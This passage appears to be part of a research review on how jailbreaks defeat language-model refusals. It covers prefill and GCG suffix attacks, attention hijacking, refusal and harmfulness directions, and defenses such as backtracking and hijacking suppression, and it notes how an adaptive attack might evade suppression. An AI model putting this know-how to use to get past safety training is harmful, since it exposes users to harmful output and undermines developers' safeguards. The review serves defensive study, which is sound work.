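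Kwon then blocked attention from the first few generated tokens to the prefill, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. When the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt was removed instead, the refusal rate was 1%. Blocking attention later in the answer had almost no effect. The base version of the same model provided the most informative test, because it has no safety training and so no trained refusal to suppress. There, the same block reduced harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left them at 64%. A 7-billion-parameter base model gave similar results. Kwon concludes that a prefill works mainly through ordinary prediction from preceding text.

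When Kwon prefilled an equally affirmative opening that promised a poem, the model produced no harmful instructions, so the content of the opening matters as well as its agreeable tone. The result is better explained by the model staying consistent with a particular answer than by a general habit of agreeing.

The base-model comparison is good evidence against the idea that prefilling must disable a special safety mechanism. It does not explain all of the compliance, since the chat model still complied about three-quarters of the time with the attention blocked. When the block lowered the probability of the compliant continuation, the chat model also shifted more of that probability to refusal words than the base model did, so safety training has some effect, which Kwon measured but could not fully explain. Kwon detected refusals by matching phrases and ran the main experiments on models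 with fewer than 4 billion parameters.

The role of format is less clear, and Wei and colleagues place it under both of their explanations. If a user forbids long words, the model is unlikely to give its usual professionally worded refusal, which they count as a case of competing objectives. An unusual output format such as JSON, a standard way of structuring data, may also fall outside what safety training covered, which they call mismatched generalization. An attack that dictated a JSON style succeeded on 34% of their prompts with GPT-4 and 9% with Claude v1.3, but those rates don't show which explanation applies.

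Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, found that models can follow a sentence's structure at the expense of its meaning. They describe a model that learned to answer "France" when asked where Paris is, and gave the same answer to a nonsense question with the same sequence of parts of speech. In OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, placing a phrase typical of chain-of-thought training data before each of 1,000 harmful requests cut the refusal rate from 40% to 2.5%.

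Sentence structure is only part of the reason. When Shaib and colleagues replaced words in the phrase with synonyms but kept the grammatical pattern, refusals fell only to 35.7%, so the exact wording evidently mattered a great deal. Phrases typical of mathematics data sometimes raised refusals, to as much as 78.5%. The experiment also changed the structure of the prompt, whereas a model that keeps to a format is maintaining the structure of its answer. The study supports the broader point that models can associate certain phrasing with a kind of task, and that this association can override safety training.

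Sometimes software, rather than the model, keeps the output in a given format. Constrained decoding, which *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) describes as integrating constraints into the generation process, restricts the model to text that fits a schema. If the schema leaves no room for a refusal, the model can't write one, whatever its activations represent. A successful attack under those conditions would be weak evidence that the model itself tends to keep to a format.

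There is much less direct circuit evidence for the role of format than the Haiku study provides for grammar. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Shaib and colleagues examined activations, so format adherence is a plausible explanation for some jailbreaks, but its mechanism has not been demonstrated.

### Teaching a model to turn back

Recovery training teaches a model to refuse partway through, but the harmful opening stays on the user's screen. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) added a reset token to the model's vocabulary. When the model produces this token, the software discards everything written so far and shows the user only what follows. The discarded text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write a safer reply.

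The model was trained in two stages. It first imitated examples in which a partly unsafe answer was followed by a reset and a safe answer. Preference optimization then rewarded useful resets and discouraged resets that replaced a safe answer with an unsafe one. Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety prompts after imitation, but on 49.9% after preference training. Unsafe answers to ordinary harmful prompts fell from 5.2% to 1.5%, and the success rate of prefilling fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. Since the comparison model rarely gave unsafe answers to the ordinary harmful prompts, many of the resets must have been unnecessary. Resets delayed the first visible word by about a second on the safety tests, though the model almost never reset on ordinary tasks.

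Zhang, Chi and colleagues observed that models continue unsafe text once they have begun it, and guessed that judging a partial answer would be easier than preventing every bad one. They did not examine how a model detects that its answer has become unsafe.

Discarding a whole long answer because of one bad sentence is wasteful, so *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) proposed returning to any point in the answer and replacing only the faulty passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplified the procedure. Its model outputs the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete, and the software removes them from the visible text. During reinforcement learning, a second model judges the result. The reward is +1 for a safe answer or a successful correction, −0.2 for a failed correction, −0.5 for an unnecessary deletion and −1 for an uncorrected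 violation.

Sel and colleagues tested the method on attacks that insert harmful material partway through an answer. For Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate fell from 81% to 3%, compared with 18% for representation rerouting. Supervised training on corrections had already lowered it to 5%, so reinforcement learning added little. Reinforcement learning mattered more on ordinary harmful requests, where it cut the success rate from 16% to 1%. In a separate test on such requests, preventing the trained model from backtracking raised the rate from 1% to 18%, which suggests that most of the benefit came from correcting bad answers rather than avoiding them. This work, too, started from observed failures and the inefficiency of earlier methods, not from an analysis of the model's internals.

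The improvement that Sel and colleagues report against GCG and decoding attacks may not come from a like-for-like comparison. They describe training Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, but their success rates for these attacks on an undefended model match, to the decimal, those that Qi and colleagues reported for Llama 2 7B.

*Any-Depth Alignment* grew out of both observed behavior and an analysis of hidden states. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues observed that inserting the template tokens that normally open the assistant's turn often made the model refuse, even in the middle of a harmful answer. The first version of the defense relies on this observation alone. It inserts the tokens periodically, which restored Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to more than 95% after 500 tokens of harmful text. The team also found that harmful and harmless answers were much easier to tell apart from the hidden states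 at the inserted tokens than from those at the latest word of the answer. This led to a second version, which uses a probe instead of checking whether the model refuses.

*The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) is the clearest case of a defense built from an internal analysis. Deng, Yang and colleagues studied an attack that moves a cue to continue from inside the user's turn to just after it. They copied the activations of one attention head at a time from a run in which the attack succeeded into a run in which the model refused, and measured how the output changed. They then switched off the most influential heads, calling a head a safety head if attack success rose and a continuation head if it fell. In Llama 2 7B, attack success on one benchmark was originally 16.0%. Amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%, while amplifying three safety heads lowered it to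 4.4%.

Their defense uses both groups. For each new token, it runs the model normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. It then combines the scores that the three runs give to each possible token:

z = z_normal + α(z_safety − z_continuation)

On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, this steering reduced the success rate from 26% to 11% for Llama 2 and from 36% to 9% for Qwen2.5 7B. With randomly chosen heads, the rates fell only to 24% and 30%, so the choice of heads mattered. Deng and colleagues then trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered one, which removed the need for three runs and lowered the rates to 9% for Llama 2 and 8% for Qwen2.5. Ordinary safety fine-tuning did about as well on Llama 2, at 8%, but worse on Qwen2.5, at 18%, and it harmed both models' ability to follow instructions more.

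This defense depends on the analysis, because it requires finding the heads first. The heads may not compete in the way their names suggest. Deng and colleagues sorted them by their effect on attack success, and a head might help an attack without representing any drive to continue. They tested two chat models and no base model, so they could not make Kwon's comparison. They also evaluated the defense only on the kind of attack they had derived it from.

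### Why suffixes are not just prefills

Qi and colleagues proposed that shallow alignment helps explain why several attacks work, including GCG. The link seems natural, since GCG also optimizes for a compliant opening. If the suffix only produced that opening, a model that recovers from compliant openings should resist GCG about as well as it resists prefilling.

Recovery training reduced the success of prefilling much more than that of GCG. On the same set of instructions, prefilling's success rate fell from at least 42.1% to at most 4.5%, while GCG's fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Zhang, Chi and colleagues found the same pattern in their backtracking version of Llama 3 8B, where GCG succeeded 16.5% of the time and prefilling 2.6%. This surprised them, because prefilling guarantees the opening that GCG can only try to obtain. They speculated that GCG's meaningless suffix itself puts the model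 in an unfamiliar state. The suffix also stays in the prompt, where every later token can attend to it. The success rates show that the suffix does more than secure the first few words, but they are not enough to identify its other effects.

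## How adversarial suffixes capture attention

Researchers have looked in the attention heads for the other effects of GCG's suffixes. Since later tokens cannot affect earlier ones, a suffix leaves the model's activations on the preceding request unchanged. It can prevent a refusal only by changing the information that the template tokens and the answer receive from the prompt.

### One suffix and eight heads

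Arditi and colleagues examined this in their paper on the refusal direction. They took one suffix that worked on many different requests to Qwen 1.8B and 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. They ran each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length as a control, since any added text might distract the model. At the last token before the answer, they measured the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the refusal direction, which shows how closely the two point the same way. The similarity was high for the plain instructions and stayed high with a random suffix, but it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix.

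They then looked for the components responsible, measuring each head's direct contribution to the refusal direction as

contribution of head h = r̂ᵀoₕ

where oₕ is the vector that head h adds to the stream. Arditi and colleagues selected the eight heads with the largest contributions on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend to the instruction. When the adversarial suffix was present, they attended to the suffix instead, and their contributions to the refusal direction fell sharply.

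Such a shift matters because a head's attention weights add up to one, so more attention on the suffix leaves less for the harmful words. Suppose a head would add 5 units along the refusal direction if it attended only to the harmful words, and nothing if it attended only to the suffix. With 80% of its attention on the harmful words and the rest on the suffix, it adds 4 units. With only 20% on the harmful words, it adds 1. The model's activations on the harmful words are the same in both cases, but much less of their content reaches the position where the answer starts in the second.

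Arditi and colleagues warned that their account was not comprehensive and covered only one model and one suffix. They also only observed the heads, without moving the attention back to the instruction to see whether the refusal returned, so the shift in attention and the loss of refusal could both have been side effects of something else.

Later work supports parts of the account on a larger scale. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to generate 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful questions on four models, or 40,000 suffixes in all. For each pairing of a suffix with a question, they calculated how far the suffix pushed the model away from refusal:

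push = r · x(question alone) − r · x(question with suffix)

The suffixes that also worked on other questions were mainly those that pushed the model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction. Shifts at right angles to that direction had a smaller effect that varied between models. Similarity in meaning between the original question and the new one explained at most 4.8% of the variation in success. How a suffix shifts activations along the refusal direction therefore seems to matter much more than the topic it was made for, though this study did not trace the effect to particular attention heads.

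*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a group of attention heads in the early layers that respond to harmful requests but are strongly suppressed under attack. Intervening on eight of them raised attack success from 0% to more than 95%. Losing their signal is therefore enough to prevent refusal, although according to the paper, real attacks may also work in other ways. A different group in the middle layers stayed active when the attack succeeded, so the model was still detecting harm while it complied.

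This may help resolve a disagreement. Arditi and colleagues saw the refusal direction almost vanish, but they note that Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that suffixes barely alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues later found.

### Cutting the path and restoring it

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) carried out the interventions that the 2024 analysis lacked. They worked mainly with about 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B. Some of these suffixes worked on only a few harmful instructions, while others, which the researchers call more universal, worked on many.

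One of their tools was attention knockout, which stops chosen tokens from reading chosen earlier ones. In each head, the weight that token i gives to token j comes from a score sᵢⱼ:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

Setting an attention score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, and the remaining weights grow so that they still add up to one. The prompt stays the same, and all other tokens can still attend to the suffix. A researcher can therefore block one attention path at a time and check whether the attack still works.

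Blocking the path from the suffix to the template tokens just before the answer removed most of the suffixes' effect. Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow because it operates at these last few positions, before the model has written anything.

A knockout can show that an attack needs a path, but not that the path is enough for the attack to succeed. To test that, the researchers used patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. They recorded the activations at the template tokens during successful jailbreaks and inserted them at the same positions in failed attacks. This could make a failed attack succeed. The prompt in the patched run still contained the failed suffix, so the change at the template tokens must have caused the success.

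These results may explain why the same training affects suffix and prefill attacks so differently. A prefill comes after the template tokens and cannot alter them. Kwon's probe still detected harm at the end of the prompt when a prefill succeeded, so a model trained to recover can presumably use that signal later in the answer. A suffix comes before the template tokens and changes what they contain. If it removes the signal that would have led to a refusal, the model has less to draw on when it tries to recover. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, for example by repeating the knockout on a recovery-trained model.

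### The dominance score

Attention weights are an imperfect measure of influence. A head might give a token a large weight but copy almost nothing from it, or give it a small weight and copy a large vector. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore measured what each part of the prompt actually adds. At a given template token and layer, the attention output y is the sum of contributions from every token the heads read. If y_S is the part that comes from the suffix, its dominance is

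D = (y_S · y) / (y · y)

Dominance is the suffix's share of the attention output, measured along the output's direction. Suppose the whole output y is (2, 0) and the suffix contributes y_S = (1.8, 0.3). Then y_S · y = 1.8 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.6 and y · y = 4, so the suffix's dominance is 3.6 / 4 = 0.9. The rest of the prompt contributes (0.2, −0.3) and has a dominance of 0.1. The suffix's 0.3 in the second coordinate doesn't count because the rest of the prompt cancels it.

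The scores of all the parts add up to one, but a single score can be negative or greater than one. If the suffix contributed (2.4, 0) and everything else contributed (−0.4, 0), the suffix would score 1.2 and the rest would score −0.2, because the rest would point in the opposite direction from the final result.

GCG suffixes had unusually high dominance, and the more universal ones tended to have more of it, with a correlation of 0.55 across suffixes. A plausible explanation is that when a suffix supplies nearly all of what the template tokens receive, their state hardly depends on the request, so the suffix should have much the same effect whatever the user asks. When a suffix is less dominant, the request affects that state more, and a more obviously harmful request might still trigger a refusal.

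The model still answers the question the user asked, so it cannot have lost the request altogether. Tokens in the answer can attend to the request directly, without going through the template tokens. Probably the suffix mostly affects how the model begins its answer, and the model gets the subject from the request as it writes.

A correlation of 0.55 is moderate, so many suffixes must be more or less universal than their dominance would predict. The dominance score also measures only how much of the attention output comes from the suffix, not what that output does. A long, harmless paragraph after the request could also dominate the template tokens without moving them away from refusal. Ball and colleagues' push complements the score by measuring the effect on refusal, though it doesn't measure how the suffix produces that effect.

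It remains unclear why meaningless strings attract so much attention. *LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* offers an explanation based on attention sinks, tokens (such as punctuation or the marker that opens a text) that receive a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens. Its experiments indicate that suffix tokens tend to become sinks, which would mean that GCG exploits an attention pattern models already have. Reducing the sinks' influence cut attack success by up to 84%, and the paper traces the effect to the refusal direction.

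### Hijacking suppression

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their analysis to develop a training-free defense called hijacking suppression. While the model processes a prompt, the defense scales down the largest 1% of the individual attention contributions from the user's text to the template tokens. It covers all of the user's text because a deployed system has no labels showing which tokens, if any, belong to an adversarial suffix. The defense therefore also weakens the strongest contributions in ordinary prompts, so it is useful only if the model still works well on those prompts.

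Hijacking suppression cut attack success from about 60% to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1, while scores on tests of general ability fell by about two points or less. The defense clearly came from an analysis of the jailbreak, because its designers had to know which positions the suffix acts on and that a few very large contributions carry much of its influence. They also used this insight to strengthen the attack.

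The drop in success also supports the explanation, since the defense weakens exactly the contributions that the analysis identifies as the cause. But the defense is far from a complete solution, because nearly one attempt in four still works on Llama 3.1, and an attacker who can try several suffixes would succeed more often.

### Other attempts to redirect attention

*Attention Slipping* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2025) reached a similar conclusion at about the same time with a simpler measure. The measure is the attention a model gives to the harmful request during an attack, divided by the attention it gives to the same request without the attack. On Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio across all heads and layers was about 0.8 when GCG started with an unoptimized suffix of 60 tokens, and about 0.3 after 2,000 steps. The unoptimized suffix lowers the ratio simply because it makes the prompt longer, so most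 of the fall from 1 came from the optimization. The paper reports the same pattern on three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and with two attacks that do not use suffixes.

The attention sharpening defense divides the attention scores by a temperature below one before turning them into weights. This makes large weights larger and small ones smaller. If two parts of a prompt have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.69 and 0.31. The total attention on the prompt stays the same.

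Sharpening increases attention to whichever part of the prompt already has more of it, and in a successful suffix attack that may well be the suffix. Hu and colleagues address this possibility by arguing that the model is more likely to refuse if attention settles on the request, and may lose track of the request and produce something irrelevant if attention settles on the jailbreak text. Both outcomes count as a failed attack, so a lower success rate doesn't prove that the defense works by restoring attention to the harmful words. It might also work by making the model less able to follow the prompt.

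Hu and colleagues tested sharpening on jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded against the undefended models. An average of 51% still worked, ranging from 28% on Gemma 2 to 75% on Mistral 7B, and the average win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 83.2% to 80.7%. They also adjusted Token Highlighter, an earlier defense that weakens selected words in the user's prompt, until it blocked about as many attacks. At that setting, 48% of the attacks worked and the win rate was 82.9%. Token Highlighter, which was not designed around attention, thus gave slightly more protection and lowered the win rate less, though sharpening takes less compute because it needs no gradients.

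*DETAM* (2025) intervenes more selectively. It compares attention patterns in failed and successful jailbreaks to find the heads that differ. While the model runs, it shifts those heads' attention toward the user's core intention and away from the attack tokens. The paper acknowledges that changing more heads impairs the model's writing, particularly in models without safety training, and that the method was tested on a limited set of attacks.

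### When the adversarial text comes first

All of these defenses assume that a jailbreak draws attention away from the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) reports an exception, found by using GCG to optimize a prefix instead of a suffix. In successful prefix attacks on Llama 2 7B, most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial text, and only the earlier layers did the reverse. The other models showed the same trend. A model can therefore attend closely to a harmful request and still comply with it.

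This doesn't contradict the knockout experiments, which concerned suffixes. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the answer, whereas Ben-Tov and colleagues studied the template tokens before it. Eddoubi and colleagues also averaged attention weights, which can be small even when a contribution is large. The order of the text may matter in a more basic way, because a request that follows the adversarial text can attend to it, and the request's own activations may therefore change before any later token attends to them. The template tokens could then attend fully to the request but get an altered version of it. That would fit the extra attention in the early layers, although Eddoubi and colleagues did not test this explanation. They suggest combining attention with other internal measures, such as the refusal direction.

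If adversarial text can work in this way, hijacking suppression may act in the wrong place. It weakens unusually large contributions to the template tokens, but an altered request might need only contributions of ordinary size. The defense might still work against such attacks if some of their influence also reached the template tokens directly. Measuring attack success rates with suppression switched on would settle the question, but Eddoubi and colleagues did not do this.

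### Limited tests and little uptake

Ben-Tov and colleagues developed their explanation using a 2-billion-parameter model and one family of attacks. Their knockout, patching and suppression results agree closely, which makes the explanation convincing for GCG on models of that kind. It is much less certain that suffixes affect the largest current models in the same way, or that they pose much of a threat to those models.

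*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested GCG suffixes optimized on Qwen3-4B against seven other models. They worked between 24% and 30% of the time on the much larger Qwen3-235B, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a model, while a difference in model family often does. These were prompt injections, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, so the rates for harmful requests could differ. The results also cover only suffixes optimized on a different model from the target. A developer who ran GCG on its own closed model could find suffixes that outsiders cannot, and could check whether they dominate the template tokens as GCG suffixes do in Gemma.

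There appears to be no published test of hijacking suppression against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker searches for suffixes while the defense is running. This is a serious gap because the defense acts on the largest 1% of contributions, and the GCG search that produced the original study's suffixes did not penalize large contributions. With suppression running, the search would favor suffixes that spread their influence more evenly, if such suffixes exist and the algorithm can find them. Such suffixes may be rare, in which case the defense would hold up well, but the existing results cannot show this.

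Hu and colleagues ran GCG against their own defense, attention sharpening, and report that it remained robust, particularly on the models that were easiest to jailbreak without it. This is mildly encouraging for attention-based defenses in general. But sharpening changes the whole distribution of attention and has no cutoff for an attacker to stay below, so the result is weak evidence that suppression would also hold up.

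Other researchers have used the attack that came out of the analysis more than the defense. *SlotGCG* (2026), for instance, uses the strengthened attack as a baseline, but hijacking suppression is not among the six defenses it tests. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes rescaling the output of selected attention heads, a defense closely related to hijacking suppression. It reviews four earlier defenses that act on heads, but neither the review nor the experiments include hijacking suppression.

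Obidov and colleagues' approach also raises doubts about how much it helps to identify the responsible heads first. They note that earlier methods choose which heads to change before deciding how to change them. AttentionSwitch learns both together, from as few as 30 example prompts, and adjusts each head's output according to the head's query at that token. They compared it with ASGuard, which first identifies the heads that a jailbreak exploits and then learns a fixed adjustment for each. After training on 120 examples, a DeepSeek model with AttentionSwitch rejected 98.5% of prompts from nine attacks. It rejected 62.7% with ASGuard and 61.7% with no defense. OpenChat-3.5 rejected about 97% with either method, but it answered 97.0% of harmless prompts with AttentionSwitch and only 70.8% with ASGuard.

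The two methods also scale the heads differently, so the choice of heads may not explain the whole gap. AttentionSwitch still draws on interpretability research, because its designers started from evidence that attention heads specialize. But they did not need to know that suffixes draw attention away from a request, or which heads are affected, because the training procedure chose the heads.

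## Do different jailbreaks share one mechanism?

Studies that measure many attacks at once suggest that most successful jailbreaks weaken the model's refusal signal, but in different ways. The attacks look dissimilar on the surface, and include suffixes that draw attention away from a request, personas, and prefilled answers. If they all act on the same internal signal, a defense that protects that signal could also stop attacks that nobody has invented yet. Refusal-feature adversarial training was designed on the assumption that attacks share such a mechanism.

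### Vectors that carry over between attacks

Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, gave the best-known evidence for a shared mechanism, a year before the study of transferable suffixes that Ball also led. They applied 24 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests on Vicuna 13B, an open chat model with weak defenses. For each type they calculated a jailbreak vector, the average change that the jailbreak makes to the residual stream at the end of the prompt:

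v = mean of [x(request with jailbreak) − x(request alone)]

The vectors for the 12 most successful types pointed in broadly similar directions, mostly with cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. To test whether this similarity mattered, the researchers took 20 successful prompts of each type, subtracted one of the vectors at every token after the instruction, and counted how many prompts still worked. Subtracting the vector for prompts that forbid the model to use the usual language of refusal stopped every prompt of 11 types, including personas and fictional settings, and 19 of the 20 prompts that split a request into pieces. Even the least effective vector, the one for prompts that ask for a Wikipedia article, left only about 13% of prompts working on average.

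The controls make the result less clear-cut. A random vector of the same length left 79% of the prompts working. Translating requests into Italian jailbroke Vicuna only 3.7% of the time, but the vector derived from those translations left just 38% of the prompts working. Ball and colleagues attribute the Italian vector's effect to noise, but it blocked about three times as many prompts as the random vector did. Some of what the jailbreak vectors share may therefore come from changing a plain English request in any way, but not all of it can, because all 12 blocked many more prompts than the Italian vector.

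Steering of this kind shows that a direction can control the model's behavior. It is weaker evidence about how an attack worked in the first place. Suppose a model's state had only two coordinates, harm and refusal, and a plain harmful request produced (4, 4). A disguise that hides the harm also removes the reason to refuse, giving (1, 1). A second attack leaves the harm visible but blocks the refusal, giving (4, 1). The two jailbreak vectors are (−3, −3) and (0, −3), with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Subtracting the disguise's vector from the second attack's state gives

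(4, 1) − (−3, −3) = (7, 4)

Refusal is back at its original level, so the vector derived from the disguise attack also stops an attack that doesn't disguise anything. Averaging the two attacks is similarly misleading, because their mean state of (2.5, 1) suggests that jailbreaks partly hide harm, when one attack hides most of it and the other hides none.

Successful attacks all have to overcome refusal, so some similarity between their vectors is expected. Restoring refusal also seems easier than removing it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) used the average difference between harmful requests that got past a model and those it refused. Subtracting this difference made the model refuse nearly all the requests that had got through, but adding it to refused requests let only 20 to 70% through.

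### Probes that fail on new attacks

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts, which they describe as 35 attack methods applied to 300 harmful requests (strictly, that makes 10,500). On each of five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained probes to predict whether an attempt would succeed. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. A linear probe calculates

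p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability, so only the position of x along the single direction w affects the prediction. The non-linear probes were a network with one hidden layer of eight units and a small transformer, both of which can combine several directions.

The probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two when the test prompts came from the same attacks as the training prompts. Kirch and colleagues then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of training in turn and tested the probes on it. Average accuracy on the left-out attacks fell to between 41% and 64% on four of the models, depending on the probe, where guessing would give 50%. It was 74% to 79% on Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety training. Non-linear probes did no better overall than linear ones. Kirch and colleagues conclude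 that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt.

An accurate probe shows that information is present in the activations, but a probe that fails to transfer is harder to interpret, because it may have learned to recognise attacks instead of the cause of their success. On Qwen2.5 7B, for instance, the best attack worked more than 60% of the time and the median attack 10%, so a probe could predict success fairly well just by identifying which template a prompt used. This would not help with an unfamiliar template, even if the new attack worked by the same mechanism as the familiar ones.

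The probe could also have the right direction but the wrong threshold. If a long template shifts every prompt by the same amount along w, the probe might label all of them as successes. If only 10% succeeded, its accuracy would be 10%, even if it ranked every successful prompt above every failed one. This could explain accuracies below 50%, such as one probe's 41% on Qwen2.5.

The steering experiments support a shared mechanism better than the transfer results do. Kirch and colleagues adjusted the models' activations until a probe predicted jailbreak success or failure, then tested the effect on 100 plain harmful requests. Without intervention, the models complied with 21.0% of them. Steering with the small-network probe raised compliance to 41.0% when aimed at success and lowered it to 4.8% when aimed at failure, while the linear probe moved it only to 27.8% and 15.2%. Since the requests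 contained no jailbreaks, the probes must have captured something that affects compliance beyond the particular attacks they were trained on. The researchers acknowledge that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

Ball and colleagues' finding that one correction can stop many attacks is therefore compatible with Kirch and colleagues' finding that one reading of the activations cannot reliably predict which attacks will succeed.

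### Refusal and affirmation in seven attacks

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, looked for a common pattern in individual attention heads and MLPs. They ran seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models and scored how much each component favored a word that begins a refusal over one that begins an answer. For Llama 2 7B these words were "Sorry" and "Sure":

refusal score = o · u(Sorry) − o · u(Sure)

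Here o is the component's output, and u is the vector the model uses to calculate a word's final score. One head in layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 contributed most to answering harmless ones. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna 7B, a further-trained version of Llama.

The table gives the activity of both heads under each attack. For the refusal head, 1 is its activity on plain harmful requests, and for the affirmation head, 1 is its activity on harmless requests.

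| Attack | Method | Llama 2 7B: refusal | Llama 2 7B: affirmation | Vicuna 7B: refusal | Vicuna 7B: affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Suffix search | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a second model | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| AutoDAN | Genetic search over prompts | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GPTFuzz | Mutation of human-written templates | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
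| DeepInception | Nested fictional scenes | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | Rewriting inside a routine task | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| CodeChameleon | Conversion to code completion | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

He et al. conclude that all seven attacks suppress refusal and promote affirmation, but their measurements vary by attack. In Llama 2, GCG and PAIR leave the refusal head fully active and raise only the affirmation head. GPTFuzz suppresses the refusal head and has little effect on the affirmation head, while DeepInception suppresses the first and raises the second. The averages across the seven attacks, 0.57 for refusal and 0.72 for affirmation, hide these differences by suggesting a moderate change in both heads.

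The same attack can also affect two closely related models differently. ReNeLLM reduces the refusal head to 0.38 in Llama 2 but leaves it at full strength in Vicuna. The GCG result differs from that of Arditi and colleagues, who found that a suffix sharply reduced the contributions of the main refusal heads in Qwen 1.8B. They measured contributions to the refusal direction instead of to particular words, so the two results may not conflict, but neither supports a single account of how suffixes work across models.

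He and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Jailbreaks that scored as safer on a probe tended to shift the two heads further, with correlations from 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. These correlations don't show that one change causes the other, and some agreement was likely because the researchers used the probes' directions to choose the two words, then used those words to find the heads.

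He, Wang and colleagues caution in *JailbreakScope*, a later version of the study, that an accurate probe does not show that a model relies on the same information when it refuses. Similarly, the head scores measure what a head adds to the output, but a researcher would have to change the head's activity to find out whether an attack depends on it.

### Separating harm from refusal

A probe that distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones may be detecting the coming refusal rather than the model's recognition of harm, because a chat model refuses most plain harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. Some of the probe directions in *JailbreakLens* correspond to words such as "Sure" and "cannot", which suggests that they track refusal. Ball and colleagues built what they call a harmfulness vector in much the same way as Arditi and colleagues built the refusal direction. In one of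 their examples, the tokens they treat as the end of the instruction belong to the template that opens the assistant's turn.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues addressed this problem by collecting harmful requests that a model answered and harmless ones that it refused, all without jailbreak templates. The model's representations of these requests cluster by harmfulness at the instruction's last token and by whether the model refuses at the last token of the chat template. The team chose these positions because deleting the chat template tokens after the instruction made models refuse harmful requests much less often. Among the neighboring positions they examined, only the instruction's last token showed clusters that matched harmfulness. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of only about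 0.1.

The layer matters as well as the token, since *HARC* found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Two studies of the same attack can therefore reach different conclusions about harm just because they read activations at different layers or tokens.

Ordinary steering can't be used to distinguish the two directions, because adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests. To separate them, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No". For harmless requests, adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

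A reader of the team's online summary pointed out that "No" is not a refusal here, because the model is answering the question. If the refusal direction simply promotes negative words, an unchanged "No" is weak evidence about the model's judgment. The same test is more informative on a harmful request. Asked about someone who wants to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". A direction that represented harm should have made "Certainly" more likely. The team accepted in its reply that the refusal direction may produce the words of a refusal without representing a decision to decline.

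Zhao and colleagues then measured where jailbreak prompts fell relative to the clusters for harm and refusal. The prompts generally scored low on refusal, but some still scored high on harm. This supports the earlier explanation that the disagreement over suffixes arose because Arditi and colleagues measured refusal while Zou and colleagues measured harmfulness.

The choice of attacks probably also contributed. According to Ball and colleagues, the earlier work covered only two types of jailbreak on Vicuna. When they applied the earlier method to Vicuna with many more types, harmfulness appeared to fall for most of the successful ones. Because their vector may partly measure refusal, this result does not show that the model had stopped recognising harm.

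### Harm features that feed refusal features

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how the two signals are connected. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into features much as the transcoder in the Haiku study does, but it reconstructs the activations at one layer instead of predicting an MLP's output:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

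Each aᵢ is the strength of a feature, dᵢ is its direction, and b is a constant. For each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers selected the ten features closest to the refusal direction. They estimated how much each feature affected the first word of a refusal and kept the 20 most influential overall.

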